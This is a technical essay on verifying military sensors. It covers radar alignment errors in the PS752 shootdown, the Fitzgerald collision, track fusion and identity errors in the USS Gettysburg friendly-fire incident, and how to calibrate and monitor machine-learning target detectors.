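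The Canadian team accepted that a misalignment was likely and that the operator probably mistook the airliner for a hostile target, but not that the misalignment explained the shootdown. The missile experts they consulted said the misalignment should not have affected the operator's view of the aircraft's speed or climb, and an airliner climbing after take-off does not behave like an incoming cruise missile. The team did not know how precisely this Tor displayed altitude, so it remains unclear how easily the operator could have seen the difference.

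An alignment error might also have misdirected the operator's attention. Air-defence crews often have a sector to watch, marked on the display. If the Tor's crew had set theirs to face Iraq, at a displayed bearing of 250°, the sector would really have covered 143°, the direction of the airliner. A real attack from 250° would have appeared on the display at 357°, probably outside the marked sector. The experts thought such a sector could have led the operator to fixate on targets inside it, but nobody has established that he was using one.

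IFF may not have helped. The experts warned that the Russian interrogators fitted to some Tors may transmit in a different frequency band from the one airliners' transponders answer. If so, a missing reply would have shown nothing about the aircraft. The team could not determine whether this Tor had IFF equipment or, if it did, whether it was switched on.

How long the error went unnoticed is disputed. Iran's final report puts the mistake at 04:54, when the crew moved the vehicle 100 metres, and says the system then stayed on standby until 06:07. The Canadian team found this hard to believe. The Tor would probably have driven such a short distance under its own power, which does not normally require a new alignment. A vehicle carried on a trailer with its power off is more likely to lose its north reference, but the team could not confirm that this had happened. They also doubted that a unit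 on the highest alert would have left its radar off for over an hour.

| Version of events | Time the error was on the display before PS752 appeared | Earlier departures from the airport in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Error present since the unit arrived, radar on throughout | About 6 hours | 9 |
| Error introduced at 04:54, radar on at once | About 80 minutes | 4 |
| Error introduced at 04:54, radar off until 06:07 | About 7 minutes | 0 |

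The Government of Canada concluded that a misalignment of this size "should have been obvious" to the unit's immediate command. It reasoned that the operator had to contact his superiors to identify aircraft, so he very likely did so for earlier departures. These airliners would have appeared to come from the south-west. Commanders with a wider picture of the traffic should have noticed the mismatch and either corrected it or told the crew to stand down.

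This argument is persuasive if the radar was on. In the first two versions, there were several chances to compare the display with airliners that the military had cleared or at least knew about. But the exchanges with command are inferred from Iran's stated procedures, and neither government has published a record of them. In the third version, there would have been no earlier departures to compare, and no airliner landed at that airport in those minutes either. The Canadian team's experts conceded that a radar on standby would have made the error harder to find. Nobody fired at the earlier flights, which also fits the third version fairly well, but the same would have happened if commanders had identified each flight correctly.

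The failed message is just as uncertain, because the Canadian team could not confirm that the operator ever tried to call. They noted that a network failure should have affected other missile units too, but Iran has not indicated that it did. They found no evidence of jamming and thought an overloaded network or overloaded staff was a more likely cause.

Iran could settle much of this by releasing the command network's logs and the data from the Tor's recorders, which might show when the radar came on, what heading the crew entered and whom they contacted. When the Canadian analysis was published, Iran had not released these records or the evidence against the ten officials it had indicted. The Canadian criticism of Iran's planning is sound even without the records. The military had placed a missile unit on high alert beside the flight path of an open international airport, and its protection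 for departing airliners depended on information that may never have reached the crew.

### Comparing the display with the outside world

An alignment error leaves the radar picture consistent with itself, so a crew can find it only by comparing the picture with an outside reference. The simplest reference is a surveyed mark, such as a radio mast whose coordinates are on the map. The crew calculate its bearing, aim the antenna or an optical sight at it, and check that the display shows the same bearing. The mark should be far away so that an error in the crew's own position has less effect. If they are 50 metres wrong about their position, the false bearing error can be up to 1.4° for a mark 2 km away, but at most 0.3° for one 10 km away.

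An independent heading source can also check alignment when there is no mark in view. Two satellite-navigation antennas a few metres apart on the vehicle show which way it is facing, and so does a separate gyrocompass. An ordinary magnetic compass may be several degrees wrong beside a steel vehicle, so it cannot confirm an alignment to within half a degree, but it would have exposed an error of 107° at once. The source has to be independent because a second screen that takes its heading from the same navigation unit will show the same error.

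Operators can use aircraft in flight to test a radar while it is operating. Most airliners broadcast their positions through ADS-B, and friendly military units report theirs over a data link. Iranian ground stations received PS752's broadcasts properly until the first missile exploded. A receiver connected to the Tor's display would have shown an airliner at 143° when the radar showed an unidentified object at 250°.

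The computer needs a sensible way to pair the two reports. At a range of 10 km they would have been 16 km apart, and software that only looked for matches within 2 km would have treated them as separate aircraft. For this check, the computer should compare range, height and speed, which an alignment error does not alter. A crew can do a similar check by hand. Some countries with older missile systems mark the civilian air lanes on the radar display, according to the Canadian team's experts. If one airliner after another appears outside the lanes by the same angle, the radar's north is probably wrong.

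To measure the error, the crew take n objects with known positions. For each one they subtract the expected bearing from the displayed bearing, which gives the differences d₁, d₂ and so on up to dₙ. Then

estimated alignment error = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

uncertainty of the estimate = s / √n

where s is the random error of a single comparison. Bearings start again at 0° after 360°, so a displayed 2° against an expected 359° is a difference of 3°, not −357°.

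If s is 0.5° and the crew use 16 objects, the uncertainty in the average is 0.5 / √16 = 0.125°. The average will be within 0.125° of the true error roughly two times in three, and within 0.25° about 19 times in 20. An average difference of 0.4° over 16 objects is therefore good evidence of a misalignment, while 0.4° on a single object could easily be chance. An error as large as the one in the PS752 case is more than 200 times the random error, so one correctly matched airliner would be enough to reveal it.

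Averaging removes only errors that vary from one object to the next. If the crew have entered their own position wrongly and all 16 airliners are leaving along the same route, every comparison has nearly the same error. A 500-metre error in the crew's position could put the average nearly 1° out for aircraft 30 km away, however many aircraft they include. Old position reports cause a similar problem, because an airliner flying at 250 m/s moves 500 metres in two seconds. The known objects should therefore lie in different directions and have recent position reports, and repeated readings of one aircraft should count as one object.

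The spread of the differences is also informative. If fifteen are close to zero and one is 40°, the radar is probably fine. The odd one may come from a bad match, a faulty navigation system or a deliberately false broadcast.

The same comparison can test coverage. The crew count the known aircraft within normal range that do not appear on the radar, and note where they are. Missing aircraft in one direction suggest a blanked sector or a hill in the way. If distant aircraft are missing in every direction, the threshold may be too high or the radar may have lost sensitivity.

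### The radars of USS Fitzgerald

Ships have an equivalent of ADS-B called the automatic identification system, or AIS, which broadcasts a vessel's name, position, course and speed. The destroyer USS Fitzgerald was receiving AIS signals on the night of 17 June 2017, when it collided with the container ship ACX Crystal off Japan and seven of the destroyer's sailors died. Like other US Navy ships at the time, the Fitzgerald was not transmitting its own position.

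In *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* (2020), the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, describes what the destroyer's crew saw on their radars. When the ACX Crystal was about 12 nautical miles away, the officer in charge of the bridge noticed two vessels on the bridge radar, though three were approaching, and had trouble getting the system to track them. She could see the ACX Crystal's lights at about 10 miles. Some minutes later, the sailor responsible for the surface picture in the combat information center, the room below that supports the bridge, returned from a short break and scanned his own radar. He saw nothing at first, though the container ship was by then probably between 6 and 9 miles away. He later noticed a contact suddenly appear on AIS, too late to prevent the collision.

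Two groups on the ship therefore had very different pictures of the water around it. Either could have discovered this by asking the other, but they communicated poorly, and the officer on the bridge did not ask the center for help.

The NTSB criticised the crew's training, fatigue and tracking of nearby ships, but did not list the radar settings among its eleven findings. The U.S. Navy also attributed the accident to multiple failures by the sailors on watch. The only equipment fault that the crew reported on the bridge or in the center was a radar display that was completely shut down and so could not have misled anyone. The NTSB's findings do not establish whether the container ship was missing from the radar in the center because of how the crew had set it, or was on the screen and the operator overlooked it.

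## Combining reports from several sensors

A warship may have four sources of information about one aircraft: its own radar, an IFF reply, another ship's radar, and the position that the aircraft sends over a data link. The command system merges their reports into one symbol. The merged position is usually more accurate than any single report, but the symbol can look the same whether four sources support it or only one, and whether the last report is one second old or thirty. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, whose IFF was faulty, shot down a US Navy fighter. The people watching the cruiser's screens did not know about the fault.

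### From reports to a track

Each radar report carries a time stamp showing when the radar measured the target's position, because the report may take a second or two to cross a network. If two ships are tracking a fighter flying at 250 m/s and their clocks differ by one second, the positions they report for the same moment will differ by 250 metres, even if both radars are perfect.

The computer then predicts where the fighter should be at the time of the new report:

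predicted position = last position + velocity × time elapsed

If a target is moving east at 250 metres per second and its last position is four seconds old, the computer predicts that it is now 1,000 metres farther east. In a step called correlation, the computer compares the new report with the predictions for all nearby tracks, and either adds the report to one of them or starts a new track.

When the computer adds a report to a track, it moves its estimate part of the way from the prediction to the report, and gives more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error. With p for the expected error of the prediction and r for that of the report,

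share of the difference to move = p² / (p² + r²)

expected error of the new estimate = pr / √(p² + r²)

If the prediction's expected error, p, is 60 metres and the report's, r, is 80 metres, a report 100 metres from the prediction moves the estimate 36 metres towards the report. The new estimate has an expected error of 48 metres, which is smaller than that of either the prediction or the report alone.

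The track also needs an identity, which may come from an IFF reply, the aircraft's own position report, its radar emissions or its flight plan. A good identification should last until the aircraft lands, but the computer attaches it to the track. If the radar loses the aircraft and starts a new track a minute later, the new track may be labeled unknown.

Finally, the ship shares the track. On Link 16, the unit with the best data normally reports each track, which keeps duplicates off the network. The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) network lets ships exchange radar measurements instead of finished tracks, so each ship can build the same track from the combined measurements.

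### Testing whether a report fits

A report will almost never land exactly on the prediction, so the computer has to decide how large a difference to accept. The standard test scales the difference by its expected error:

d² = (difference east / expected error east)² + (difference north / expected error north)²

The expected error combines the errors in the prediction and the report. In the example it is √(60² + 80²) = 100 metres in each direction. Radars usually measure range more accurately than bearing, which makes the errors in the two directions correlated. Real software therefore uses the general form d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν, where ν is the list of differences and S is the matrix of their expected squared errors and covariances, which measure how the errors vary together.

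If the report belongs to the track and the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that d² exceeds a threshold g in two dimensions is e^(−g/2). To accept 99% of correct reports, a designer sets that chance to 0.01, which gives g = −2 ln 0.01 = 9.21.

| Difference between report and prediction | d² | Result at a threshold of 9.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m east, 150 m north | 6.25 | Fits |
| 300 m east, 50 m north | 9.25 | Just fails |
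| 870 m north | 75.7 | Fails |

A 1° alignment error shifts an aircraft's reported position by 870 metres at 50 km, as shown in the last row. A misaligned radar can therefore produce a second track for an aircraft already on the screen. If the IFF reply goes to one track and the radar reports go to the other, the crew see a friendly aircraft with an unknown one beside it.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a report belongs to a track, because reports from two aircraft flying 200 metres apart could both pass. Correct reports also fail 1% of the time, so a radar that reports every four seconds will produce one or two failures in ten minutes by chance. Software usually waits for several failures before it starts a new track.

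The same number, d², can help a commander check the sensors. If the software's assumptions about errors are right, d² averages 2 in two dimensions. Over 50 independent reports, the average should fall between about 1.5 and 2.6 roughly 19 times in 20. An average of 6 would mean the sensor is less accurate than the software assumes, or has an alignment or clock error. This check runs on ordinary traffic and takes no time from the crew. The average has to include the reports that failed the test, because an average of only the accepted reports cannot exceed 9.21 and leaves out the worst errors.

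The test gets less strict the longer a track goes without a report, because the fighter might have turned since the last one. After 20 seconds, the expected error might have grown from 100 metres to 1,000. The computer would then accept any report within about 3 km instead of 300 metres, an area about 100 times larger. If there is one other aircraft for every 100 km² of sky, the chance of finding another aircraft in that area rises from 0.3% to about 25%.

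### What merging can hide

Two radars that each have an expected error of 100 metres give a merged error of 71 metres. If one fails, the error returns to 100 metres. Nobody will notice a 29-metre change on a screen that covers 100 km of sea, and the symbol moves as smoothly as before, so the loss becomes obvious only when the second radar fails too.

Stale data is information that stays on the display after its source has stopped updating it. At 250 m/s, a symbol that stays where it was is 5 km behind the aircraft after 20 seconds. Some systems keep moving the symbol along its predicted course, which is better if the aircraft flies straight. But if the aircraft turned 90° just after the last report, the moving symbol would be 7 km away from it, and it would look more up to date than a frozen one. How old a position can safely be depends on the speed:

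maximum age = tolerable error / speed

If the tolerable position error is 1 km, a report can be at most 4 seconds old for a fighter at 250 m/s and 67 seconds old for a ship at 15 m/s, so a single age limit would be wrong for most tracks.

A wrong merge joins reports of two different objects. When a friendly aircraft and an unidentified one cross, their tracks can swap, so the unidentified aircraft gets the friendly label and the friendly one is shown as unknown. Both symbols continue without a break, so nothing on the screen indicates that the labels have swapped.

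Two reports that seem to confirm each other can also come from one source. Suppose ship A classifies an object as a missile and sends the track to ship B, which has no radar contact of its own. An officer on ship B sees the missile symbol and reports it by voice, and the crew of ship A take this as confirmation. If 10% of such objects are missiles, and ship A is ten times as likely to classify an object as a missile when it is one as when it is not, the first report raises the probability to 53%. A second, independent report of the same reliability would raise it to 92%. A copy of the first report should leave it at 53%, but the crew may act as if it were 92%.

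The same mistake distorts the position. If a computer merges a report with a copy of itself, it calculates an error of 71 metres when the real error is still 100. The consistency test then becomes too strict and starts to reject good reports from other sensors, including those that might have exposed the mistake.

### A missile that only existed on radar

Checking a track against another sensor matters most when the track has only one source. On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery in Iraq fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley described how interference had created the false track. A working radar elsewhere covering the same airspace should have detected nothing at the false track's position.

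A crew checking a track against a second radar needs to know whether that radar could have seen the object. Suppose the track has a 50% chance of being a real missile, and the second radar detects 90% of real missiles in that area. If it detects nothing, the probability drops to 0.05 ÷ 0.55 = 9%. If it was pointing elsewhere or a hill was in the way, the probability stays at 50%. Two radars close together might also pick up the same interference, and a second false track would then look like confirmation.

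The Defense Science Board found in 2005 that the connections for this kind of comparison were mostly missing. It judged that neither the links nor the ability to correlate tracks from different sensors was good enough for Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft to routinely exchange data and match each other's tracks. People tended to assume that these systems already did so.

### What each track should show

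Each of these problems calls for a particular piece of information beside the track:

| What the symbol can hide | What the system should show |
|---|---|
| A source has failed | Which sources are reporting, and which should be but are not |
| The data is stale | The age of the last report from each source |
| The track combines two aircraft | How far the sources disagree, and any break in the track since it received its identity |
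| One source counts twice | The unit and sensor that made the original measurement |

An invented example shows the difference this would make. The screen shows an unknown aircraft heading for the ship. It has not answered IFF, and a second ship also calls it a missile. Together these look like good reasons to fire. The operator then opens the list of sources:

| Source | Last report | Content |
|---|---|---|
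| Own radar | 2 seconds ago | Position and speed |
| Own IFF | No reply | Interrogator failed its last check |
| Aircraft's position report over Link 16 | 95 seconds ago | Friendly fighter, on a course that leads to this position |
| Second ship | 3 seconds ago | Missile, copied from this ship's own track |

There is now no independent evidence of a missile, and one old report that the aircraft is friendly. The software can build such a list only if every message carries its origin and time of measurement across the network. Once a ship merges two reports and discards these details, nobody who receives the merged report can recover them. The crew could not read a list like this for every track on a crowded screen, but the system can keep the information for all of them and show it for the track that the ship is about to fire at.

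### USS Gettysburg before the shootdown

The Gettysburg coordinated air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts, which were fighting Houthi forces from Yemen. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, it fired SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The first missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew ejected, and the second narrowly missed. CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, points out that everyone involved had Mode 5 IFF and Link 16. The Navy's investigation, which it published with heavy redactions in December 2025, found that much of this equipment had not been working properly.

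Air Force Times reports that both systems had been failing for weeks. Link 16 had regular outages, and the strike group had done little about a series of IFF faults. Business Insider, which saw the investigation before its release, reports that the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the ship's core interoperability system early in the deployment. The problems affected functions including identification, track reporting and mutual tracking.

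The IFF failed in several ways. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes a passage in which sailors described old IFF data staying on the display, Mode 5 data not appearing, IFF not correlating with CEC, and "spiral tracks", presumably false tracks that curl instead of following an aircraft. The faults were intermittent, so a crew could have seen the system working an hour earlier. The correlation fault is especially dangerous because the track on the commander's screen can fail to become friendly even when the aircraft replies correctly and the ship receives the reply.

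*How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (Defense-Aerospace, 2025) says the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average, citing an unnamed "account of the report". This figure may be unreliable. It does not appear in the more detailed coverage by Air Force Times and TWZ, and Defense-Aerospace also seems to have mistaken GMT for local time when it gave the time of the shots. Even if the figure is correct, the effect of the breakdowns depends on how long each one lasted. Eleven one-minute breakdowns would put the systems out of action for less than 1% of the day, while eleven one-hour breakdowns would do so for 46%.

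The ship's crew was also poorly placed to notice what was missing. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and had returned to the Red Sea three days before the shootdown. Its crew took no part in planning the air strikes on Yemen that the carrier launched on 21 December. The air wing's air defence plan for that night did not reach every unit involved, and the Gettysburg's captain, the group's air defence commander, had not fully approved it.

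### The night of 21 December

The aircraft left at about 17:00, and Link 16 was down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Americans had expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern. It also meant the aircraft in the air no longer matched the original plan.

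The ship then lost several more ways of recognising the jets. It reduced the coverage of its main radar, the SPY-1, while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. An E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft overhead, had problems with its radar. Some radio messages between the returning aircraft and the ships went unacknowledged, and people on the Gettysburg came to believe that all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

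The watch in the combat information center changed while the jets were returning, according to The Washington Times (2025). The new operators did not know about the IFF fault, and the fighters appeared to them as unknown. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

At 23:25 GMT the Gettysburg fired a missile at the first jet, which it had classified as an anti-ship cruise missile. The jet's crew had been watching the ship and at first thought it was firing at a drone. Around the same time, the strike group's legal officer noticed "blue tracks", the colour for friendly forces, on the contact that the group had been treating as a cruise missile, and then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us."

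The command network therefore held two contradictory identities for the same object, and a lawyer was the first to notice. Published accounts do not explain which source had turned the track blue. It might have been a late IFF reply, a restored Link 16 message or another unit's track. An automatic alert that two displays disagreed about a target would have been more useful than relying on somebody to notice the colour.

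The second shot came 92 seconds after the first, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025). The strike group's battle watch captain, who could have stopped the engagements on the admiral's behalf, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. An order within the first minute might have prevented the second launch. The cruiser nearly fired at a third jet before somebody on board shouted "abort".

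AP says the ship stopped the second missile shortly before impact, which would mean that somebody had recognised the mistake while the missile was in the air. But the jet's crew told investigators that they saw the rocket motor burn out, and that the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them and exploded in the water, which fits a miss just as well.

### Faults, training and missing information

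The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists a lack of joint training, of cohesion and of "forceful backup", meaning people did not speak up firmly enough to stop a mistake. It does not mention the IFF or Link 16 faults. The investigation itself cited them but placed most of the blame on the captain's decision to fire.

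Investigators concluded that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports. Some watchstanders had been on duty for more than nine hours. Even without IFF or Link 16, the crew could have learned that several jets were still in the air by counting takeoffs and landings and confirming the count with the carrier by radio.

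But the person about to fire may not have information that others in the strike group have. After a change of watch, the new operators did not know that the IFF was faulty. Better training might have led them to ask the people they replaced, but they would not have needed to ask if the system had shown the fault beside every unknown track.

Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* gives a more detailed account of how the friendly identity may have disappeared. Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three cruisers of this kind, wrote it before the Navy published its investigation and relied on unnamed sources. He says at least one operator on the Gettysburg did receive a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet, but the ship then shut down part of its radar for the helicopter and lost track of the jet. When the radar picked up the jet again, the crew identified it as an incoming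 missile.

The Navy's findings support Eyer's account of the helicopter and the radar, but press accounts of the investigation do not confirm that anybody had identified the jet earlier. If Eyer is right, the ship had correctly identified the jet and lost that identification when the track broke. The remedy would be for the computer to compare each new track with recently lost ones. If an unknown aircraft appears where a friendly one should be by now, the computer should at least add a label to indicate this.

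Eyer also says that a second operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the message got stuck in the ship's software. According to him, the same program could also hold up Mode 5 replies and the position reports that friendly aircraft send over Link 16. These three kinds of message would normally count as independent ways to recognise a friend. If all three passed through one faulty program, they could fail together, and missing all three would be no stronger evidence of an enemy than missing one.

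Eyer also mentions a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16 at all, in which case the software would have had no position report to lose. The two failures would look the same to the crew. Engineers could tell them apart by recording messages both when the antenna receives them and when they reach the display. Counting messages continuously at both points would also warn the crew during operations. If the antenna received 40 position reports in the last minute and only 25 reached the display, the fault is on the ship.

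He adds that the ship automatically sends a Mode 5 challenge before firing, and that the missile system will not fire at a target that gives a valid reply. This safeguard works only when the reply gets through, so if the IFF fails, the system can still fire. A safer design would also check the interrogator's condition and require a deliberate override when it is poor or unknown. That could delay a shot at a real incoming missile, so the crew would need to know about the fault and decide on their response well before one appeared.

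### The same fault on other ships

A Navy officer told reporters that the fault in how the Gettysburg's IFF worked with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting in the region, and the Navy had found software problems in Aegis that posed some risk to their crews. By December 2025 it had spent over $55 million since the shootdown on correcting Aegis deficiencies and had started 15 training initiatives. The officer said the software repairs were still under way.

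Comparing reports from several ships will not reveal a fault they all share. If two cruisers run the same program and it drops the same messages on both, both will show a friendly jet as unknown. To catch the error, a commander needs a source that does not depend on that program, such as a radio call to the pilot or the carrier's list of aircraft still to land.

Later testing found other weaknesses in the equipment that produces the merged picture. In the 2025 financial year, the Navy tested a version of Aegis on USS Chosin, a cruiser of the same class as the Gettysburg. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* reports continuing concerns about hardware reliability and software stability in both the SPY-1 radar and the Aegis display system. These may not be the faults that affected the Gettysburg, but a list of sources and ages runs on the same displays, so crews also need a way to tell when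 a display has stopped updating, such as a clock that the display software redraws every second.

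## Sensing that relies on machine learning

The checks described so far suit sensors that measure something definite, such as a distance, a bearing or a coded reply. A drone's camera supplies only pictures. Newer command systems turn these pictures into tracks using a trained model, which is software whose settings come from labelled examples instead of written rules. The model finds the objects in each picture and labels them, for example as "tank". If the scene differs from the training examples, the label can be wrong even when the camera and the computer pass every built-in test.

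### A working sensor with a wrong answer

A model of this kind converts an image into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and outputs a box around each object with a label and a confidence score. Training adjusts the model's weights, often millions of them, until the outputs match the labels on the example images. A trained model has no list of criteria to examine, unlike Patriot, whose criteria for a missile investigators of the Tornado's loss could see were too broad.

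Engineers can store a test image in the equipment and check that the model still produces the expected output. This shows that the weights and the processor are intact, but it does not test how the model will handle a new scene.

Models trained on simulated images can perform poorly on real ones. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, several of them from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained models to tell ten types of vehicle apart in synthetic aperture radar images. A moving radar produces these images, which look something like photographs of the ground. Real ones are expensive to collect, so the researchers trained the models on 806 simulated images. The models then identified between 11% and 26% of real vehicles correctly, when guessing would give 10%.

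Adding heavy random noise to the simulated images during training raised the accuracy on real ones to between 73% and 92%. The researchers chose the noise level by testing on those same real images, so these figures are probably a little too high.

Each range covers 50 models that had the same design and training images and differed only in their random starting weights. A test result therefore applies only to the trained model that produced it. If engineers retrain that model, even on the same images, somebody has to test it again.

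Verification has to cover the sensor's health and settings, the condition of the images that reach the model, and the model's competence, meaning how often it is right on scenes like the present one. Nobody can measure competence directly in the field, because nobody there knows the right labels yet. Engineers rely on monitors that give indirect evidence:

| Monitor | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
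| Image-quality check | The picture | Estimate of blur, noise and other damage |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | The model's internal description of the picture | Distance from familiar pictures, with a warning above a limit |
| Calibrated confidence | The model's score, adjusted on test pictures with known answers | Estimated chance that a detection is right |
| Prediction set | The model's scores for all possible labels | A list that should include the right label at a stated rate |
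| Different kind of sensor | Two reports on the same object | Agreement or disagreement |
| Operating limits | Height, angle, weather, terrain and target types | Whether anyone has tested the model in these conditions |

### Damaged images

Fog, vibration, dirt on the lens or electronic noise can spoil a picture while the camera itself works as specified. *WiSE-OD*, a benchmark for infrared cameras, shows how much this can matter. *WiSE-OD* (2025) reports the following detection scores for one version of a model, where higher is better, with simulated damage to the test images:

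| Test images | Detection score |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 77.6 |
| Out of focus | 52.5 |
| Motion blur | 51.7 |
| Random noise | 28.1 |
| Zoom blur | 18.0 |
| Snow | 7.9 |

In this test, simulated snow cut the model's score by nine-tenths even though the camera had no fault. Real snow might do more or less harm.

An image-quality check examines the picture before the model processes it. The simplest versions measure brightness, contrast and edge sharpness. They can give false warnings over a calm sea or an empty desert, where even a perfect picture has few edges. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) describes a more capable version, a network that learns to group pictures by how they have deteriorated. In the paper's tests, this network gave clearly better warnings than monitors that use only the object detector's own output. The best of those monitors used the detector's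 plain confidence score.

If heavy fog hides every vehicle, a monitor that averages the confidence of all detections has nothing to average. The crew then see an empty picture and get no warning, as they would with a radar that had lost its sensitivity.

The image-quality check fails when the picture is sharp but shows something that was never in the training images. It can also give a warning when the model would have been accurate. The most accurate models in the radar experiment were trained on images with so much added noise that the images looked very different from real ones.

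### Unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs is meant to catch the sharp picture of a strange object. In the version that Rainey and colleagues tested, the model's last internal layer describes each image with 256 numbers. The monitor compares this description with those of 10,000 noisy simulated images like the ones used in training, and measures the distance to the nearest. It gives a warning when the distance exceeds a limit, which the researchers set so that about 1% of familiar images would exceed it. They reported results for four of their models:

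| Test images | Share flagged as unfamiliar | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1.3–1.6% | High |
| Simulated, without the noise | 48–92% | High |
| Real, from about the same angle | 16–32% | Lower |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 82–96% | Lower |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | No right answer available |
| Random noise | 100% | No right answer available |

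The monitor flagged all the images unrelated to vehicles, but it was much worse at predicting which images of vehicles the models would get wrong. One model's monitor flagged 92% of the 1,345 simulated images without noise, although accuracy on those images was high. The same monitor gave no warning for 70% of the real images from a similar angle, where accuracy was lower. On the images from a steeper angle, the model with the most warnings was also the most accurate.

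The researchers concluded that this kind of detection "cannot be used as a proxy measure" for a model's performance. A monitor based on a different statistic gave similar results. The steep-angle set had only 114 images of two vehicle types, and all the models had the same design, so other combinations might do better. But the result rules out a simple display that shows green for familiar pictures and red for unfamiliar ones. A warning is a good reason to look at the picture or ask another unit, but a label without a warning may still be wrong.

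### What 90% confidence should mean

A model's confidence score is a number produced by training, and it can be used as a probability only if the model is well calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, about 90 of every 100 detections marked 90% are right, as are about 60 of every 100 marked 60%.

Even with perfect calibration, the number of correct detections out of 100 marked 90% will vary by chance, usually between 84 and 96. Out of 1,000, it will usually be between about 880 and 920, so a tester who wants to tell 90% from 87% needs around a thousand labelled detections at that confidence.

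To measure calibration over the whole range, testers put detections with similar scores into groups and compare each group's average confidence with the share that was right. An invented test of 200 detections might give:

| Confidence | Detections | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 78 | 78% | 12 points |
| 70% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0 points |
| 50% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |

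The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and gives larger groups more weight:

expected calibration error = Σ (detections in group / all detections) × gap

In this example, the measure is 0.5 × 12 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 7 points. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a study of infrared detection of people, credits Guo and colleagues with the modern version of the measure and with the finding that deep networks are systematically overconfident.

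A common repair, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw score by a constant T. For a yes-or-no decision with raw score z,

adjusted confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

With T = 1.74, a confidence of 90% becomes 78%, which matches the accuracy of the first group in the table. But the same T lowers 70% to 62%, although detections in that group were right 70% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy still falls from 7 points to 3.4, so the repair is worthwhile. It doesn't change the order of the detections or find anything the model missed.

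The result also depends on what counts as a correct detection. A common rule accepts a detection if the overlap between the model's box and the true box is at least half of the total area they cover. If the model's box is shifted by 3 pixels both horizontally and vertically, the overlap is 89% for a vehicle 100 pixels wide and high, but only 32% for a person 10 pixels wide and high. The rule therefore rejects the second detection, even though the model has found the person. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) deals with this problem in infrared pictures from drones. Training that penalises such detections as errors lowers the model's confidence in them when it should be high.

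Scores that were well calibrated in a test can be wrong in the field if the mix of vehicles changes, even if the pictures look the same. Suppose that half the vehicles in the test were tanks, and that vehicles given a score of 90% were tanks 90% of the time. Such a score multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a tank by nine. If only 5% of the vehicles on a real road are tanks, the odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 9 to 19, so the probability is 32% although the screen still shows 90%.

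Calibration doesn't measure how many objects the model missed. If there are 120 tanks and the model makes 100 detections at 90% confidence, of which 90 are right, its calibration is perfect but it has missed a quarter of the tanks. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews experiments on road scenes where this distinction mattered. Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector on one collection of driving images and tested it on another, and most of its errors were missed objects. Kuzucu and colleagues improved a detector's calibration in fog by adjusting its scores, but the fog still made it worse at locating objects. Both groups had set their detection thresholds on familiar images, so there was no guarantee of how many objects the detectors would miss in new conditions.

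### Prediction sets

A prediction set replaces the single label with a list, and the method for building it, conformal prediction, comes with a guarantee. Suppose engineers have 99 test images with known labels and want the list to include the right label at least 90% of the time. For each image, they subtract the model's confidence in the right label from 1, so a high number means the model did badly. They sort the 99 numbers from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the limit. In general, with n images and an acceptable error rate α, they take number

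k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

If the limit is 0.80, the list for a new picture includes every label with a confidence of at least 20%. A vehicle that scores 55% for tank, 30% for truck and 15% for bus gets the list "tank or truck". This list is more useful to a commander than "tank, 55%" because it includes the alternative that somebody needs to rule out.

The 90% is easy to misread because it applies to all pictures together. Out of 1,000 lists, up to about 100 may leave out the right label. If 400 of the lists contain only one label, and 80 of the 100 failures are among them, those 400 answers look certain but are wrong 20% of the time.

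The guarantee can also hide poor performance on a rare type of object. If 95% of vehicles are trucks and the rest are tanks, the list could include the right label for 94% of trucks but only 14% of tanks and still reach 90% overall. In a battle where half the vehicles are tanks, the overall rate would drop to 54%.

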